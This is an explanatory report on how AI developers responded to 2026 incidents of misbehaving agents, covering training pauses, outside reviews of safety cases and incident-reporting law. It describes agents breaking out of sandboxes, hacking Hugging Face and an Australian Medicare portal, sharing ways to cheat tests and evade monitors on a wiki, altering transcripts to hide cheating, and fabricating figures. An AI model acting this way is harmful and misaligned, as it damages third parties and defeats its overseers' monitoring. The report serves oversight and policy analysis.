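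Suppose, for example, that a round of tests has a 40% chance of causing one unit of harm, and that without the results the developer has a 1% chance of making a training or release mistake that causes 100 units. Testing is then safer, because the expected harm is 0.4 units with the tests and 1 unit without them. But if the developer also holds back training and release until the results arrive, most of the second risk disappears and the pause mainly causes delay.

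OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and some of their tests. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, secure environments first, which was sensible because it restored some of the measurements before the riskier training resumed. It kept its largest run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

Another reason to pause training as well as tests is that training may produce the dangerous behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This suggests that pausing only the tests could leave one cause of the incidents in place, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

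Anthropic had already intervened in training twice before the summer. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Even then, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitor's warnings, and flawed environments stayed in use.

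Developers also worry about losing ground to competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a stronger objection to a long halt in training than to a few weeks without hacking tests. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research, yet it released Astra a little over six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic was also slowing down, so the events of that summer do not show how much ground a company would lose by pausing alone.

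### Whether the pauses were late, narrow or self-judged

Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the AI research group Palisade Research, said OpenAI should have paused work on Astra as soon as it learned of the Hugging Face attack. "It's definitely late," he told The Wall Street Journal after the August 7 announcement. He may not have known about OpenAI's earlier restrictions, which it described publicly on August 18. Those restrictions applied to advanced models throughout its research clusters, which partly addresses his criticism but does not excuse OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings it had received before the attack.

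Some safety experts argued that the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The models had found an unknown flaw and carried out a long attack on Hugging Face without being told to, which resembles the second part of the definition. But it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the strategy was new in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It has since deactivated the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, as Fortune (2026) also reported, so a halt could now affect only work on that model's successors.

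Others said the companies had stopped too little. Gizmodo accused both of paying "lip service" to enforceable limits while continuing their own development. The criticism is fair about the scope, since neither company stopped all training, but both did more than make public statements. OpenAI held back its largest run, and Anthropic suspended hacking evaluations it needed to assess new models. OpenAI told Axios that its changes were part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to Hugging Face.

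The companies have a weaker answer to the objection that they judged themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. He also said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. By then, both companies had described stronger sandboxes and tools that could stop a run, but outsiders could not check whether these were good enough to justify restarting. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, but published their summary nearly two months after the large run resumed.

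Anthropic agrees that decisions within one company are not enough. It had previously argued that it did not need to pause immediately as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the whole industry's pace. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Any such mechanism would need rules for what happens after an incident, because both companies' existing conditions for halting or delaying development depend on what their models can do.

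## Outside review of developers' written safety claims

Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and lets METR test the evidence and reasoning. METR had been doing these reviews for almost a year by the time OpenAI and Anthropic resumed their testing and training. Unlike an incident investigator, a reviewer of a written safety claim starts from the developer's argument and asks which facts it depends on and how the developer established them.

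METR has increasingly thought that Anthropic's reports make a poor case for conclusions that METR agrees with.

### The first review, October 2025

Bowman and colleagues explain that Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety policy. The report covered nine ways sabotage by Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 could contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or distort decisions in a major government. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

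METR received the full report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It could not publish the answers to the checklist.

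METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes and about the overall risk. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably change the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor objections and six significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the review's final version listed nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones.

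METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a simple bad motive "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests could miss this. AISI later found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. This supports METR's point, although cheating on a test is much less serious than sabotage.

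Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because its developer would then give it fewer opportunities to do harm. METR thought a patient model might still pretend, to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly covered how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data. METR found them reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence about how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic then stated in the report that it had shared such an estimate with METR, so readers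 knew that an outsider had considered the figure even though they could not see it.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

In March METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and the redactions in its public version, again with access to the unredacted text and other material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It objected mainly to the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for bad behaviour, because the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, and METR suspected that it had missed more.

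METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. At that time, no one had yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the model. An absence of known incidents is weak evidence when the developer has not searched most of its records. Still, the break-in does not prove METR's conclusion wrong, since it was far from a catastrophe and happened with safeguards removed.

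In May, METR reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

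In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions this time, but it based much of its argument on unpublished evidence, so readers of the report could not fully check it.

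### Low risk on weaker grounds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's misalignment rating to "low" in August and contains a longer chain of claims than the 2025 report. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report mainly covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

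On October 20 METR published a fairly brief review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

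Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none of the changes affected their conclusions.

A safety argument based on models' limited ability weakens as they improve. In 2025 Anthropic could point to Opus 4's errors on long tasks. By the summer of 2026 its models were working on hacking exercises for up to 34 hours. They were not reliable throughout, but the old argument no longer applied in its original form. Once models are capable of catastrophic harm, a developer will need good evidence about the models' motives and its own safeguards, and METR found that evidence lacking.

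### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested the argument with a method from other safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

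Google DeepMind argued from two premises that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, which the company supported with tests.

Barrett and colleagues mainly disputed the first premise. Google DeepMind had supported it by claiming that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this claim. They offered two counterexamples in which causing harm took no stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost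 of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm because Google DeepMind had not defined the term. For financial harm, the threshold was losses above $1 billion. The Knight Capital case falls below it, but the CrowdStrike case meets it and is a good objection. If an innocent mistake can pass through a company's checks and cause that much damage, a model could cause similar damage with a change that looks like a mistake. A plan with many steps might still require great stealth.

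The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also the tools and memory attached to it. They were unsure whether internal use meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They did not know whether the company had used the safety case when deciding to release the model or had written it as a research exercise.

Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit and publishing its tests. Because the safety case was public, they could criticise it without an invitation. But unlike METR at Anthropic, they could not ask for internal risk assessments or check unpublished evidence.

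### METR's assessment of four companies

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on May 19, 2026. For this report, it made its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models. METR documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. Anthropic's ratings sound less alarming, but they are compatible with this conclusion because a small rogue deployment could fail or be discovered long before it caused a catastrophe.

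This approach has an advantage over reviewing each company's report separately, because one assessor can ask all the companies the same questions. A developer that writes its own report chooses which risks to cover and what counts as evidence. METR still needed each company's permission for access.

### Access and permission to publish

METR's access to these companies was unusual. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers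 often share one connection to the model with a limit on queries, so they can run out before they finish.

OpenAI offered much deeper access in its pilot of July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that stayed there. The pilot reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, not a written safety claim, but it raised the same problem of what the reviewers could publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions.

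That restriction matters more than the length of the summary. Unless a reviewer can say that important evidence is missing, readers cannot tell a complete summary from one with a serious problem removed, so they don't know when to be cautious. METR and Redwood Research said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Reviewers have found weaknesses in the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

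| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage risk at Anthropic, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, interviews | Small redactions in Anthropic's report, which METR described and assessed; answers to METR's checklist |
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Published documents, with little company contact | No redactions, but any unpublished evidence was unavailable to the reviewers too |
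| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code and documents, some staff | The 61-page report and any redactions in the summary |
| METR on misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | No redactions in METR's review, despite Anthropic's right to make them |
| METR on AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 11 weeks of internal data, interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could say so |

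The public did not get more evidence when reviewers had more access. The October 2026 review of Anthropic had no redactions, but its reviewers had read only one document. In November, METR had far more access but could publish much less of what it learned.

### The missing evidence in November

METR published two documents on November 5. The shorter one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the same subject as the May review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News.

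In the longer document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade.

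Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions freely, say that they depended on redacted information, and list some of the evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made it harder to "check METR's work". According to Scripps News, he argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument because METR itself was worried about rapid acceleration, which publishing the methods could worsen.

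But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's own team disagreed on some points, yet readers had to trust its judgement because they could not see the evidence. A second outside team, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could check that judgement without disclosing information that would help competitors.

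The disagreement about thresholds also matters in practice because Anthropic's duties to delay development depend partly on whether its models could dramatically accelerate research. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the November report and the policy, Anthropic's models already appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Crossing it would not by itself force a delay. Outsiders cannot properly assess whether the models have crossed it while so much of the evidence is secret.

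### Whether developers act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how often companies publicly responded to findings from outside evaluators. It covers 1,120 findings in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026.

They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those findings, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

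They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or about 19%, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure is the share of warnings with no documented company response, not the share that companies ignored. It would include problems that a company fixed without announcing the fix or without crediting the evaluator. Companies may also have had too little time to respond publicly to findings from the summer of 2026. In the OpenAI pilot, the company said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Outsiders would need that verification to know whether the review had made anyone safer.

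METR's reviews of Anthropic led to documented changes, mostly in Anthropic's written reports. Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections in the final 2025 report, and METR expected Anthropic to amend the public versions of both reports it reviewed in spring 2026. Rewriting an argument is much easier than retraining a model or delaying its release, so these changes are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if METR asked for something harder.

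The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Its researchers recommend formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

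### Can a reviewer be independent of its host?

METR relies on donations, but it also uses free credits from developers for its own research and engineering. A company could therefore make METR's work harder by giving it fewer free credits in future, without stopping a payment or breaking a contract.

METR's list of its model evaluations illustrates this dependence. The only evaluations with no company involvement were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models for download. Testers can run these models without permission but still cannot see how the developer trained them or uses them internally. METR needs an invitation to evaluate models that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps private.

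The wider field has similar ties. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. The researchers traced 519 evaluations, 68% of which were the developers' own. The outside evaluators were few and worked for several developers, and some received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Some critics think this arrangement does more harm than good. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* presents two of their objections: that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies despite claiming to be, and that evaluations move the burden of proof away from those companies. The second objection applies less directly to reviews of safety reports, because the developer has to make the argument and the reviewer can reject it. But so far a developer has faced few consequences for a poor argument. METR has several times called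 Anthropic's evidence weak and still endorsed the company's conclusion, partly because of other evidence.

The argument for accepting these terms is that reviewers who refuse them would often see nothing. METR had no legal right to the internal data behind its November findings or to access unreleased models at four companies. Legally required audits could eventually give reviewers both access and independence. Until then, a reviewer that insists on complete freedom to publish may learn much less than one that accepts some redactions.

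METR's record suggests that it has not simply withheld criticism to keep its access. It called one Anthropic report far from adequate and said that another section understated how fast research was accelerating, and Anthropic let it publish both judgements. But METR agreed in all of these reviews that catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that the risk was high, perhaps shortly before an important release, when Anthropic would be most tempted to use a veto or redaction.

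### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15 Anthropic announced terms that should reduce this problem. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The evaluators can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

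McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement and had begun well before it. The heavy redactions in that assessment therefore do not show how Anthropic will apply the new terms, but they suggest that much will depend on whether Anthropic treats evidence about how it trains models as one of the limited exceptions.

Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), an article for the legal and policy site Just Security. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with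 rotating staff and decades of examined practice.

Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotation would address this, but new evaluators would need time to learn how the company works. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, was more positive. He told Global Security Mag that this was the kind of oversight people had been asking for and that he hoped it would become standard.

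Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak frankly. On October 9 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute involving communication with METR. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

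The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned around the same time. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for attention to their culture as well as to rules.

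It is unclear from the public accounts whether the three dismissed researchers broke OpenAI's policies. Even if they did, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell outside reviewers less. Explicit permission to share confidential information, like the permission Anthropic gave its employees for METR's incident investigation, would help both employees and reviewers.

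## When test incidents were disclosed and what the law requires

In 2026, test incidents often became public only months after they happened. The table divides the delay for six incidents into the time before anyone knew something had gone wrong and the time from then until publication.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Affected parties told | Made public | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
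| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By September 9 | September 9, by Anthropic | 7 to 8 months |
| Earliest of Claude's three other break-ins | April | July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | From late May | Weeks before September 4 | No known notice | September 4, by Reuters | Over 3 months |
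| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, by the Australian government | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–21 | Hugging Face already knew | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI's disclosure |
| Agents in an AISI test target outsiders | July 25–28 | July 28 | Date not published | August 4, by AISI | 10 days |

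Anthropic was unaware of its April break-in for at least 84 days, then published within a week of the first signs. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only that last week. In the two fastest cases, somebody noticed the activity within days, without searching old transcripts. Even then, AISI took six days to tell OpenAI that one of its models was involved.

Press accounts disagree about when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that Hugging Face informed OpenAI "weeks later". The first account fits the known dates much better, because OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the attack began.

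### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

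KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to July 18. According to the documents, it happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in California, so the July date is probably a mistake for June 18.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

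The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. Most of the blame falls on OpenAI, because 83 days passed between the break-in and its email, and the company had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of them. But the government also took more than a week to pass the news to its own leaders. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's inquiry will also examine why its systems failed to detect the agent.

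### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the agents' messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents.

OpenAI had evidently known for some time. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not answer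 the claim about executives.

OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The first reason is disputed, as Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt and OpenAI disagreed. The second reason is weaker, because a repeat of known behaviour on a third party's website is evidence that the problem has spread or that earlier fixes have failed.

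### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty applies to frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes models trained with less, however capable they are.

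The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

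A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These incidents include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 exempts reports to the state from California's public records law, and the office that receives them will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

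From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours. The bill legislators passed in 2025 defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, although the broader definition would have fitted the events of 2026 much better.

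Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer searches its records at all, which a reporting deadline does not require it to do.

### What the European rules cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

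The fixed deadlines that Nolan attributes to Article 55 come instead from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the Code in full. After becoming aware of an incident, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

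The Code also commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. Exceptions apply, for example, if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The commitment covers tests of the model and does not give outsiders a right to search a developer's old transcripts.

### Applying the definitions to two incidents

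Anthropic's January break-in and the Medicare breach were both discovered in log reviews, and both involved models that the public could not use at the time. The January run took place in a vendor's environment.

California's law covers unreleased models that pass the computing threshold, because it applies to developers that have trained a frontier model or have begun to. It is unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception may not apply to Anthropic's January run, because Anthropic did not intend the test to reach the real world. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and a regulator could argue that the Act's duties begin then too.

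**Was the event serious enough?** Neither incident appears to meet California's definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the public accounts describe no deception of the developer. In Europe, a regulator could argue that the January model infringed data-protection rights when it read an individual's personal information. Either case might also count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, because the Code leaves room for judgement about what is serious. It is also unclear how the EU rules treat harm that occurs entirely in Australia.

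California's reporting period runs from discovery, so for the January event it would have started in August. It is unsettled whether discovery happens when an automated search flags a transcript, when a person confirms the break-in or when the company decides that the event meets the legal definition. In New York, the governor's office said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which could give developers a reason to investigate slowly.

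If the Medicare breach had qualified under all three rules and the time limits had started running on August 12, the deadline would have been August 15 in New York, August 17 under the Code's five-day limit and August 27 in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10.

California and the EU both place the duty to report on the model's developer. Irregular, the vendor in the January case, would have a duty under SB 53 only if it had trained a frontier model itself, though it could still use California's channel for reports from the public. It is also unsettled whether a developer has "discovered" something that only its vendor knows. If it has not, a vendor can keep the developer's reporting period from starting by staying silent.

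Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about these two incidents, but the Hugging Face incident is less clear. In that incident, the agents tried to hide their cheating from OpenAI's graders and altered some transcripts, in a test of hacking skill that was not designed to elicit deception. Whether the laws cover it would depend on whether this behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

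These reporting rules also don't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, though privacy or contract law sometimes may. A report to California or EU authorities would not automatically have reached the Australian government either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when one country should bring an AI incident to others. Australia is now considering its own rules, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. KBIA reported that Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

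### What developers report voluntarily

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment incidents on September 16, 2026, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had previously disclosed such cases ad hoc, often waiting until it could combine several in one report.

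Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
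| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notice to outsiders | None |

The Hugging Face incident would have fallen under the last track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident that matters most to outsiders.

Each report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, but does not promise to publish every case. Investigators consider what is still unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether disclosure is appropriate. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new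 AI misalignment incidents*.

One of the first six reports described a model that used a stranger's access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find. OpenAI discovered that case on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so it took 114 days to publish the report. The new targets should prevent such waits in simple cases, but they cannot make OpenAI discover incidents sooner. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of them critical, and that it discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened.

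OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. A count of them would reflect how hard OpenAI looks, what it finds and what it chooses to publish, so a developer that searches harder could appear worse than one that never searches.

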